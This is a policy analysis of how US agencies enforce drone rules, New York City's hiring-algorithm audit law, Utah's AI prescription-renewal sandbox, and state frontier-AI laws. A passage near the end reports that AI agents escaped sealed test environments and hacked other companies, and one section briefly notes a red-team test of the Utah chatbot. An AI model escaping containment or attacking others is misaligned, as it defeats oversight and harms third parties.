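The 2016 audit describes a case in which the system worked. An exemption holder flew a drone one mile from a major airport, although he had to stay at least five nautical miles away unless he had a formal agreement. Local police contacted him first, followed by the FAA's district office. He said he had not read and understood his exemption, and the FAA sent him a warning letter.

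Many similar flights are sighted but never investigated. The FAA forwards pilots' and air traffic controllers' reports of drones near aircraft to the district offices, though often nobody can confirm that the object was a drone. Inspectors at one office told GAO that they received such reports daily but did not try to investigate them, because the reports rarely helped identify the operator.

In the airport case, the police reached the operator. Most of the FAA's other cases probably end because the inspector cannot identify the operator. To identify the pilot, an officer usually has to arrive before they leave.

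The officer must then preserve evidence, including the pilot's identity, the drone's registration number, and the time and place of the flight. If the officer just tells the pilot to land and go home, the danger ends but the FAA is left without the evidence it needs for a case. Videos that pilots post online can fill some gaps, but two inspectors said the FAA had not made clear how to obtain them or how far inspectors could rely on them.

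Next, the officer has to know that the FAA wants the case and whom to call. The officer can contact the district office directly or go through an assistance agent. In 2019 only these agents, about 15 people, could search the register of drone owners, so an inspector who had a crashed drone with a registration number on it still had to ask an agent for the owner's name.

The FAA usually acted once a case reached formal enforcement. Of the 158 enforcement investigations that inspectors opened in the three years, 98 led to a sanction or an administrative measure. Heavier penalties would have made little difference to the cases that never reached formal enforcement.

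### A licence plate that few officers could read

The FAA's main technical answer was Remote ID, which it calls a "digital license plate". Under a rule published in 2021, most drones must broadcast an identifier, their position, altitude and speed, and the time over a radio signal such as Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A drone with built-in Remote ID also broadcasts the location of the pilot's controls. An older drone can carry an add-on module, which broadcasts the take-off point instead. Clubs and schools can ask the FAA to designate places where people may fly without Remote ID. The FAA also considered requiring drones to report over the internet, for example through mobile networks, but dropped the idea because of practical difficulties. Someone therefore has to be within radio range to pick up the signal.

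Remote ID addresses the step where most cases seem to fail. An officer with a suitable receiver, which can be a phone, could in principle walk straight to the pilot. It works best on people who break the rules by accident, and the FAA's review suggests they are common. It works much less well on deliberate offenders, who are the least likely to broadcast a proper signal, as Crenshaw and Roberti (2026) point out in *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice*, written on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby.

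Drone operators had to comply with the Remote ID rule from September 2023, although the FAA held off on enforcement until March 2024. In a June 2024 report, GAO found that the local, state and tribal police it contacted knew little about Remote ID or how to use it in an investigation, including one local force that thought it could help. The FAA had made videos and web pages to help police fly their own drones, but none on how to read the Remote ID signal from other people's drones.

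The signal also does not contain the owner's name. To get the name, an officer had to send the identifier to an assistance agent, who typically replied within 48 hours. There were 25 such agents in the country in January 2024, and they also handled drug smuggling cases. All seven law enforcement agencies that GAO asked about this said the process would significantly delay a response. One large city force had expected to search the register directly once the rule applied, but found that it could not.

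To give police a faster route, the FAA was building an interface to its register, and the Department of Homeland Security was building an app that would let police use it. Neither agency had a timetable, although manufacturers and owners had firm deadlines for fitting the equipment. The FAA could not begin testing its interface because there was no app to connect to it. The equipment is of limited use to officers who do not know about it and cannot look up the drones it identifies.

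The FAA had finished the interface by January 2026, and at a conference in Virginia that March it showed police an app for viewing registration data. GAO then closed its recommendation that the FAA help police use Remote ID. But a conference presentation is weak evidence that patrol officers in thousands of forces now know what to do. The recommendation on the Department of Homeland Security's app remained open after its target date of August 2025, and the Department of Justice, which includes the FBI, chose not to take part in the interface.

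### New powers and one school

Until recently, a local officer who found a dangerous drone but not its pilot could do little about it. Jamming the drone's signal or taking over its controls could break federal laws on wiretapping, computer fraud and the destruction of aircraft, and only a few federal agencies were exempt. In December 2025, Congress extended similar powers to state and local police and prison staff through the SAFER SKIES Act. The FAA is still responsible for punishing drone pilots under aviation law.

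The new powers an officer may use depend on the officer's training. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) describes two certificates under an interim rule that took effect in July 2026. An officer can qualify to detect and track drones, and to warn their operators, through a free online course. To disable or seize a drone in flight, an officer must complete a two-week residential course at the FBI's training centre in Huntsville, Alabama. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that officers with only the online certificate may not disable a drone even in an emergency.

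Forces must also give at least 30 days' notice of an operation in which they might disable drones, and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on the equipment. Knowingly skipping such steps carries a penalty of up to $100,000 per violation. Prisons and other sites with continuing operations can use a standing plan for up to a year. The powers are therefore far better suited to protecting stadiums and prisons than to responding to a drone that appears without warning over a wildfire.

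By 1 July 2026 the FBI's centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, giving priority to cities hosting football's World Cup. In *The Counter-UAS Certification Bottleneck*, Rohlfing (2026) counts more than 18,500 police and prison agencies that depend on the centre. Its first class graduated in November 2025, and at the pace of its first eight months it would need about 200 years to train one officer for each agency. This estimate overstates the problem, because the school is new, many small forces will never need a jammer, and certified officers may help neighbouring forces. But an agency that does need a jammer must have several trained people to cover its shifts.

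Rohlfing, a US Navy officer, proposes that the FBI train instructors who would then teach its curriculum in the states. In October 2026, 29 governors asked for more training places and regional courses (Walsh 2026, *Governors Seek Expanded Counter-Drone Training For Law Enforcement*). Standards could slip, but the federal government could keep control of the curriculum and of who may teach it. The rule already lets the Attorney General approve more sites.

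One good reason to keep the training demanding is that a jammer can disrupt other people's communications as well as a drone's. The wireless industry association CTIA has objected to a 180-day nationwide authorisation from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates radio, because it contains no explicit safeguards against such disruption. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) reports that CTIA wants a closely monitored pilot programme first. The industry has a commercial interest in clear airwaves, but its request is sensible because local police using jammers in crowded cities are themselves running a field test that somebody has to supervise.

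Federal rules on detecting drones are also poorly coordinated. Under a rule that the FAA proposed in May 2026, a power station or similar site would have to be able to receive Remote ID signals to get a no-drone zone. Crenshaw and Roberti complain that the interim rule does not make clear whether private sites may use many kinds of radio detection without breaking wiretap law. In November 2026 the transport department announced a process for federal agencies to jointly evaluate and deploy counter-drone technology, according to Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026).

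### Heavier penalties

The FAA has moved away from its preference for education. In January 2026, following an executive order from President Trump, it made legal action mandatory for certain violations, including flights that endanger the public or enter restricted airspace (FAA, 2026). The operator in the 2016 airport case would probably now face a fine or action against his licence instead of a warning letter. The maximum penalty is $75,000 per violation.

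The published totals are small. FAA (2024) lists proposed penalties of $341,413 against 27 people between October 2022 and June 2024, an average of about $12,600. A later FAA announcement lists fines of $1,771 to $36,770 for 18 drone operations that broke the rules between 2023 and 2025. According to Unmanned Airspace, the agency also acted against the licences of eight pilots in 2025, including one whose drone became entangled with a paraglider and forced an emergency landing. These figures cover different things, so they do not show whether enforcement is rising. But the country has more than a million registered drones, so a pilot who breaks the rules has little reason to expect a fine.

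Mandatory legal action could also slow the FAA down, because its lawyers must now handle cases that an inspector might once have settled by telephone. The agency launched a programme in April 2026 that should help. First-time offenders can accept a reduced penalty if they admit liability and give up their right to appeal, and the FAA says that police will be able to report violations through the programme. The police reports may matter more, because the FAA can penalise pilots only for violations it knows about.

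In a concentrated effort during the World Cup, authorities had seized more than 500 drones by early July 2026, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026). Those charged included a 26-year-old who had been trying to film a church in Houston. But host cities had trained officers and advance notice of every match, which a town responding to an ordinary drone complaint does not have.

### Flights beyond the pilot's sight

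Drone pilots must normally keep their aircraft in view, or have an observer do so, unless the FAA gives them a waiver. Delivery companies want to fly drones well beyond that range. The FAA drafted a general rule for such flights and reopened it for comment in February 2026. In May 2026 it told GAO that the final rule was forthcoming and would settle how to share drones' positions over a network in real time.

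Longer flights would make the local officer's job harder because the pilot could be miles from the drone, though an officer can usually find out which company runs a delivery service. It would be more difficult to judge whether the company's drones can reliably avoid other aircraft without a human watching them. As with self-driving cars, that takes engineers who can examine a developer's evidence, and FAA briefings cannot prepare patrol officers to do it.

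### Drones and AI systems

Drones resemble many uses of AI more closely than robotaxis do. A few known companies run robotaxis, but drone rules have to reach a very large number of small operators, and the authorities often cannot connect an operator to a particular flight. Rules for AI software that any small business can buy or download have the same problem. A compulsory label on AI systems would have the same weakness as Remote ID, since people who intended harm would leave it off. Officials would also need to be able to read the label and trace the operator.

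The comparison with drones is imperfect because a bystander can often see that a drone is flying over a crowd or close to an airport. An applicant rejected by software that ranks job candidates has nothing similar to report, since one unfair rejection looks much like a fair one. Bias usually appears only when somebody compares many decisions, using records that the employer holds. A regulator that waits for complaints about such software will therefore start with even less information than the FAA has when a neighbour reports a drone.

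## New York City's hiring-algorithm law: an AI rule given to a consumer agency

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, requires employers that use certain hiring software to have an independent auditor compare how it treats men and women and people of different races, and to publish a summary of the results. The law is meant to give the public some of the evidence that a rejected job applicant lacks. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* describes it as one of the first laws in the world to mandate an independent bias audit of any algorithmic system. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), the department mainly enforces the city's consumer protection law and also licenses businesses.

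### What employers must do

The law covers "automated employment decision tools". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) describes these as products of machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion in hiring or promotion. Software that ranks CVs or scores video interviews can qualify. New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) excludes everyday tools such as junk email filters, calculators and spreadsheets.

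An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must post a summary of the audit on its website and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation.

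The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. An employer that uses one tool for 30 days without a valid audit therefore risks up to $44,000 in penalties, with $500 for the first day and $1,500 for each of the other 29.

Employers don't need city approval before trying a tool on real applicants, and the law sets no pass mark for the audit. An employer whose audit shows a large disparity can publish the result and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. Illinois, by contrast, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, under a law that took effect in 2026.

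This design helps explain why a consumer agency got the job. The City Council placed the hiring law in the same title of the city's code as the consumer protection law, and the hiring law's duties are much like consumer disclosure rules. An inspector who can check whether a shop displays its prices can also check whether a website displays an audit. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's complaint page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, lists a missing audit, summary or notice as the things people can report. The City Commission on Human Rights handles discrimination itself. But someone still has to judge whether a published audit is sound, which takes some knowledge of statistics.

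### How a bias audit works

A bias audit starts with each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants whom the tool selects. The auditor divides that rate by the highest rate of any group to get the impact ratio. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median.

Suppose 1,000 people, all of them Black or white, apply for a job, and the software picks 384 for interviews.

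| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 500 | 184 | 36.8% | 0.92 |
| White | 800 | 320 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black | 200 | 64 | 32% | 0.80 |
| White men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.60 |

Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.80 is evidence of possible discrimination. The tool passes that test for sex and race separately, but fails it badly for Black women. The city's rules require auditors to also report the combined categories, so an official wouldn't need to do any calculations to spot an audit that left out the last four rows.

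The source of the counts is harder to check. Suppose another 50 applicants did not state their race or sex, and the tool selected five of them. If all 50 were Black women, the true selection rate for that group would be 29 out of 150, and the impact ratio would drop from 0.60 to 0.48, but the table would not show this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list data requirements and data reliability among the problems they met while collecting audits made under the law and building software to produce such audits.

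Group size matters too. If a tool gives every candidate a 40 per cent chance of selection, whatever their group, it will pick two or fewer members of a group of ten about one time in six by chance. It will pick 24 or fewer out of 100 less than one time in 1,000. An official who treats both results as equally serious will accuse some employers unfairly.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules do not specify whether the audit should cover only the tool or the whole hiring process around it. They also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm, which evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Two honest auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same employer, and an enforcer would have to understand both methods to know whether either broke the rules.

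### What the state's auditors found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local agencies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 and called the enforcement system "ineffective". According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the state's auditors interviewed staff at the department, the Commission on Human Rights and the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, read the department's procedures, and tested how it received complaints. They also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published bias audits.

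The department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a blog post by an IT services firm. When the state's auditors made 12 test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, only three reached the department, a result DLA Piper also reports. Staff told one caller to take the complaint to the employer accused of breaking the law.

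In the review of 32 companies, the department found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential violations. The potential violations concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who did them, the audits' data and methods, and how employers had posted the results.

The figures do not show that the department catches one violation in 17, because the 17 were only potential violations that nobody had fully investigated. Some may turn out to be lawful, and both reviews may have missed other violations. Measuring a detection rate requires a set of cases in which the right answer is already known. The test calls came close to this, because the state's auditors knew that every call should have reached the department. With only 12 calls, though, the true share that got through could have been anywhere between about 5 and 57 per cent.

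The 32 companies were also unusual in that they had at least tried to comply, since researchers at Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union had already found that they had published audits. The comparison shows that the department's review was much less thorough than the state's, but it doesn't cover employers that published nothing.

### Why the department found so little

Lack of expertise was part of the problem. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that the department acknowledged its limited technical capability. The department had arranged for the Office of Technology and Innovation to help it evaluate tools, but it did not consistently use that help when deciding whether a tool fell under the law. DLA Piper adds that the department did not use its own formal "Enforcement Workbook" either. More engineers at the technology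 office would not have fixed this, because someone at the department still had to recognise that a question was technical and pass it on, which itself takes a little expertise. Some of the potential violations, such as faults in how employers posted their results, called for careful reading more than statistical skill.

The department's reliance on complaints was a more basic weakness. Applicants usually learn that software is assessing them from the notice that the law requires. If an employer sends no notice, the applicants with a right to complain are the least likely to know they have it. Applicants who do get a notice can look for the published summary, but they cannot check its numbers. Even a perfect helpline would therefore have received few complaints. The department also did little to publicize the law. Its web page lists three educational roundtables, all held in May 2023, before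 enforcement began.

The definition of a covered tool may have hidden even more. Under the department's rules, a tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on human judgement or other factors. Coverage therefore depends on how the employer uses the software, and the employer is the first to judge that. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) says that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law applies to them.

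For example, two companies might buy the same program for ranking CVs. The first interviews whoever ranks highest, so it needs an audit. The second says its recruiters give the ranking the same weight as education and experience, so it doesn't need one. If the second company's recruiters interview 98 of the 100 highest-ranked applicants, they may in practice be relying mostly on the ranking. But good education and experience also raise an applicant's rank, so the recruiters might have picked most of the same people without it. To find out, an official would need the company's rankings and interview decisions, and someone able to separate the effect of the ranking from the effect of education and experience.

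Some employers may not realise they have a decision to make. According to the IT firm's blog post, many systems for managing job applications come with AI ranking switched on by default. The firm sells help with this problem, so it has an interest in emphasising it, but it is easy to believe that a personnel manager would think such a system only stores applications.

Employers published only nineteen audits in the law's first six months, according to a 2024 count by Groves and colleagues cited in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*. That is very few for a city of New York's size, but the count does not show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a published audit may not use such software, may have concluded that its software is not covered, or may be ignoring the law, and outsiders cannot tell which. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring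 Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* found that some employers had stopped using the tools even though nobody was enforcing the law.

The definition and the reliance on complaints probably did more harm than the shortage of expertise. A team of statisticians would have reviewed the 32 companies' audits much better, but it would not have found employers that had published nothing without searching for them. Timko and Schmidt note that Local Law 144 allows the department to enforce the law proactively. The state's auditors searched federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints for the names of companies that sold or used hiring tools, but the department did not routinely follow up such leads.

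### The department's reply

DCWP told the Comptroller that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. An agency that also polices shops, storage-unit landlords and employers' sick-leave policies cannot investigate everything. But the lack of evidence is a weak sign of compliance, because a system that loses most test complaints and rarely looks for violations would find few either way.

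The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, and better records. It also agreed to consult the technology office, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for interviews and demonstrations of the tools. These changes should improve how it handles the cases that reach it.

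The agency declined recommendations to study why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, and to investigate fully the potential violations that the state's auditors had identified, though it said it might review some of them. This is unfortunate because these recommendations dealt with violations the agency does not hear about. It could have tested its own claim with a modest survey. If officials asked 100 randomly chosen employers how they used hiring software, checked the answers and found no violations, they could use the rule of three to estimate that no more than about 3 per cent of employers were breaking the law.

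### Enforcement since the audit

In 2026, Mayor Zohran Mamdani appointed Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, as the department's commissioner. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) reports that the first priorities were hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. By November the department had more money and staff, and the law firm WilmerHale counted algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early areas of focus. WilmerHale advised companies to list their automated employment tools.

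The department also has a new Research and Analytics Division, which could supply some of the technical competence it lacked. Law360's *NYC Data Chief On $131M DoorDash Wage Deal, New Division* reports that the division helped recover $131.5 million from the delivery company DoorDash for its workers. Finding underpayment in a company's records takes many of the same skills as checking selection rates. However, the division's leader described plans to use analytics for wage and hour enforcement, and the division will help with hiring tools only if someone assigns it that work.

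There is little sign so far of penalties under Local Law 144. The IT firm claims in its blog post that the department issued its first real penalties in late 2025, but the firm names no employer and gives no amounts. In August 2026 the Washington Legal Foundation was still warning employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

Lawmakers have looked for other remedies. New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic and hiring tools affect employees. Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* describes two proposed state laws that would let applicants sue both employers and the developers of the software. Lawsuits could force companies to hand over records that the department has not asked for, but an applicant would still need some reason to suspect the software before suing.

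The city has had similar trouble keeping track of its own AI. A follow-up audit by the Comptroller, reported in August 2026, found that the city had only partly carried out recommendations from 2023 on its agencies' use of AI (City & State, 2026). The city still relied on agencies to report their own tools, as Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) also notes. The Office of Technology and Innovation, which is supposed to help DCWP, replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That is progress in record-keeping, but the increase could mean either that agencies are reporting more honestly or that they are using more AI. In 2025 the Comptroller had been harsher about the state government, finding that it had no effective framework for governing AI in its agencies.

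## US state AI offices: trials approved by small new teams

Utah created a specialist AI office, whereas New York City gave its hiring-algorithm law to an existing agency that knew little about AI. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, opened in July 2024, according to Government Technology. It runs a regulatory sandbox, which lets a company try out a product under supervision for a limited time while the state relaxes some of its rules. In January 2026 the office launched a trial in which a chatbot made by the health company Doctronic renews patients' prescriptions.

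The office has few people to supervise the trial. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that a board of five AI specialists, none of them a doctor, oversees it. The agreement with Doctronic sets aside no state money for supervision and charges the company no fee that could pay for it.

### Negotiating the agreement

A company that wants an exemption submits a plan for deploying its product safely. The office vets the plan and works with the agency that enforces the relevant rules to negotiate a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with the company. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses health workers and can act against anyone who practises without a licence. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* mentions two earlier agreements, for a teenage mental health app from ElizaChat and dental diagnosis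 software from Dentacor.

The two agencies and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text, includes Doctronic's proposal as a binding schedule. The company therefore wrote most of the detailed safeguards, including the questions the chatbot asks and the way doctors check its work, and it also proposed the list of drugs. The Division promised not to pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice, or doctors merely for being the named prescriber, as long as the company keeps to the terms, but patients can still sue.

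The office relied on outside experts for the medical knowledge it lacked. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), several Utah-licensed doctors and pharmacists reviewed the drug list before the launch and had some of the riskier medicines removed.

Doctronic's proposal cites a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which the chatbot's treatment plan agreed with the doctor's 99.2 per cent of the time. The company's chief executive and a co-founder were among its authors. More importantly, the study has limited relevance to prescription renewals, because urgent care mostly involves new complaints, while renewing a heart drug safely depends on noticing what has changed since the last prescription.

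### What the chatbot may renew

The drug list has 192 entries, including folic acid, ibuprofen, antidepressants and blood thinners, and excludes controlled substances. The chatbot is not allowed to start or change a treatment.

A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the image and checks the prescription against a national pharmacy database. The patient then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the software finds no problem, it sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to the patient's pharmacy. Otherwise, it passes the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reports that each renewal costs the patient $4.

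Doctors check less as the trial proceeds. In the first phase, which covers 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, which covers the next 1,000, doctors review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy. In the third, they review only 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month.

The first phase covers too few patients to reveal uncommon errors. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent, by the rule of three. The 250 patients also average little more than one for each of the 192 drugs, so the chatbot could reach the second phase without having handled some of the riskiest medicines. Medical Economics describes a stricter test, in which doctors review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. That would be 2,250 renewals across the list's nine classes, but the signed agreement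 mentions only the first 250 patients.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often doctors agree with the chatbot, but sets no thresholds, so officials have to decide what is good enough. Doctors' rate of agreement may make the software look better than it is, because they review a decision it has already made and nothing requires them to be independent of Doctronic. The office would learn more if some doctors made their own decision before seeing the chatbot's.

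### Who performs the five tasks

Utah divides supervision among its AI office, the company and two licensing bodies. One licensing body, the Division, has legal powers. The other, the Medical Licensing Board, is a panel mostly of doctors that advises the Division.

| Task | Office | Licensing bodies | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting the trial | Decides | Division co-signs | Writes the proposal |
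| Setting conditions | Negotiates and can amend them | Division advises | Drafts most of them |
| Monitoring | Reads monthly reports | Division assists | Arranges doctors' reviews and compiles the data |
| Investigating | Can demand fuller reports | Division can act if Doctronic breaks the terms | Holds the logs and gives the first explanation |
| Stopping the trial | Can end it at any time | Division can then enforce the law again; board can only advise | Can also withdraw |

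The office is best equipped to stop the trial. It can end the agreement for any reason, and Doctronic then loses its protection from the licensing laws. The Texas motor vehicle department, by contrast, must show that a driverless car endangers the public and give the company time to fix the problem. Utah's agreement also runs for only 12 months from October 2025, with one possible extension of up to a year, so the office has to reconsider the trial even if nothing goes wrong.

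Knowing when to stop a trial is harder. Doctronic's monthly reports must cover the renewals it accepted and refused, doctors' rates of agreement, complaints, and a random selection of conversations. The random selection is useful because a doctor working for the state could read it and form an independent view. Doctronic must also report any patient harm it becomes aware of, but the agreement sets no deadline for this. It also doesn't require the company to look for harm in hospital records, so Doctronic may never learn about a patient who collapses at home and doesn't tell the chatbot.

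### Results so far

About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published an update on its web page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the cases in which doctors disagreed with the chatbot and rated them from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" on a published scale. The update does not give the number of cases in each category, which matters because a moderate error in one renewal in ten would be much more worrying than one in 1,000.

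An outside team had also tried to make the chatbot misbehave and found potential weaknesses. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely and that controlled drugs remained blocked. It had no robust evidence of benefits yet, only anecdotes about convenience, support for several languages and more thorough medical histories.

The absence of serious incidents is encouraging but limited evidence because, as with Waymo's clean record in New York, a professional was checking every decision. In July 2026, six months after the launch, doctors were still reviewing all the renewals, although Doctronic expected to move to automatic ones soon. So either fewer than 250 patients had used the service or the state was applying a stricter test than the one in the agreement.

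### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the trial immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They complained that the board had heard of the trial only once the service was live, and its chair, Alan Smith, told the Associated Press that he and his colleagues had learned of it from the news. The members argued that a refill is a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice a new drug interaction, and that patients who renew without reassessment can stay on outdated treatment for years.

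The state could have told them earlier. It signed the agreement more than ten weeks before the launch, and the agreement provides for Doctronic's results to go to the "state medical board".

The next day, the Utah Department of Commerce refused to suspend the trial in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). It pointed out that doctors were approving every renewal, that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan, and that the board's role was advisory. It invited the board to examine the trial's data and help vet future proposals. In a footnote, it also criticized the board members for agreeing on a letter outside a public meeting.

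The state had the better argument about whether to suspend the trial. As long as a doctor approves each renewal, the chatbot adds little danger, and suspending the trial would have cut off the data needed to judge the later phases. Doctors also have a professional interest in keeping the power to prescribe to themselves. But the board was right that the state should have consulted it before the launch, as the office's own memo of 6 May shows.

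Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. One was flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in people with damaged hearts. The earlier reviewers had left it in. After further clinical advice, the office proposed removing it and similar drugs. It also proposed that the chatbot ask patients on blood thinners about unusual bleeding, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, newly started drugs that could interact, such as aspirin, and recent or planned invasive procedures. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor, and all patients on blood thinners would have to see a doctor after about 90 days.

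The memo mainly concerned whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's full medical record. The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient's kidneys are failing or a doctor has decided to stop a medicine. The office considered three options: requiring either the record or a free video consultation, encouraging patients to accept one of the two, and changing nothing. It chose to encourage patients and have Doctronic record why any declined.

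The office's reasons were fairly good. Utah pharmacists can already give a patient an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval, and telehealth doctors often renew drugs for people whose records they have never seen. By one estimate in the memo, 22 per cent of Utah adults have no primary care provider, so a strict rule could exclude many of the people the trial might help most. The office also admitted that missing information matters most in long-term illness.

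However, the memo contradicts itself on the value of full records. It argues that they would add little because the list already excludes the drugs for which they matter most. A few pages later, it calls for current laboratory results before the chatbot renews three drugs that prevent blood clots, and for a blood test from patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone, although all four drugs were on the list.

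The office had also overlooked the liability limits in Doctronic's published terms of service, which any lawyer could have found before the launch without medical training. The terms stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who renewed one drug every month would pay $24 in six months, so the cap would be $200. The office proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and stop applying the cap to renewals.

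### The federal drug regulator

Utah can waive only its own laws. The federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and some experts think this includes Doctronic's chatbot. Doctronic considers its service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Its executives would not say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agreement makes the company responsible for any federal approvals and requires it to show them to the office on request.

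The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). That leaves Utah's small office to do work it would otherwise share with a federal agency experienced in reviewing medical products. The law firm Hooper Lundy expects similar disputes in Arizona, Delaware and Texas, where it is also unclear who has authority over clinical AI.

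### Speed and expertise

Supporters of state regulation argue that states can act quickly and are closer to the people a technology might harm. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has warned that states pass AI laws without the expertise to carry them out.

Utah offers evidence for both views. The office proposed new safeguards 16 days after the board's letter, while the federal road safety agency's preliminary investigations have often taken most of a year or longer. Local doctors and pharmacists also spotted the flecainide problem, but only after the launch. Utah had medical expertise available, since the board advises the same department that houses the AI office. The office hadn't asked the board, much as New York City's consumer agency had neglected its own technology office.

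States have less of an advantage with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. A doctor in Salt Lake City can judge a list of heart drugs, but knowing the local clinics does not help anyone decide whether a new model could assist a cyberattack. California and New York have still passed laws on these models, and those laws will apply unless the federal government overrides them.

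California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The office collects the reports and summarises them each year. It cannot block a model's release or order a developer to withdraw one, and only the attorney general can seek penalties. Its staff therefore mainly need to recognise urgent reports and know whom to call.

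New York's RAISE Act requires more of state officials. Large developers must register with a new oversight office, publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours and assess catastrophic risks every quarter. The office is part of the state's Department of Financial Services (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, is a technology lawyer who previously ran compliance at an AI security company. Spangler reported his appointment in September, about three months before enforcement was due to begin (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

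Gilman, a lawyer, is a sensible first hire for an office that has to set up registration and deadlines. The appointment followed several cases in which AI agents escaped from supposedly sealed test environments and hacked other companies. Gilman can check whether a developer reported such an escape within 72 hours, but the office will need engineers to judge whether the developer has understood the cause.

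In November, New York's attorney general created a separate unit to enforce the state's AI laws and investigate possible harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026). A proposed second RAISE Act would let regulators examine how companies develop their models and would require audits by independent, state-licensed auditors (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). Both would make the shortage of technical staff more pressing.

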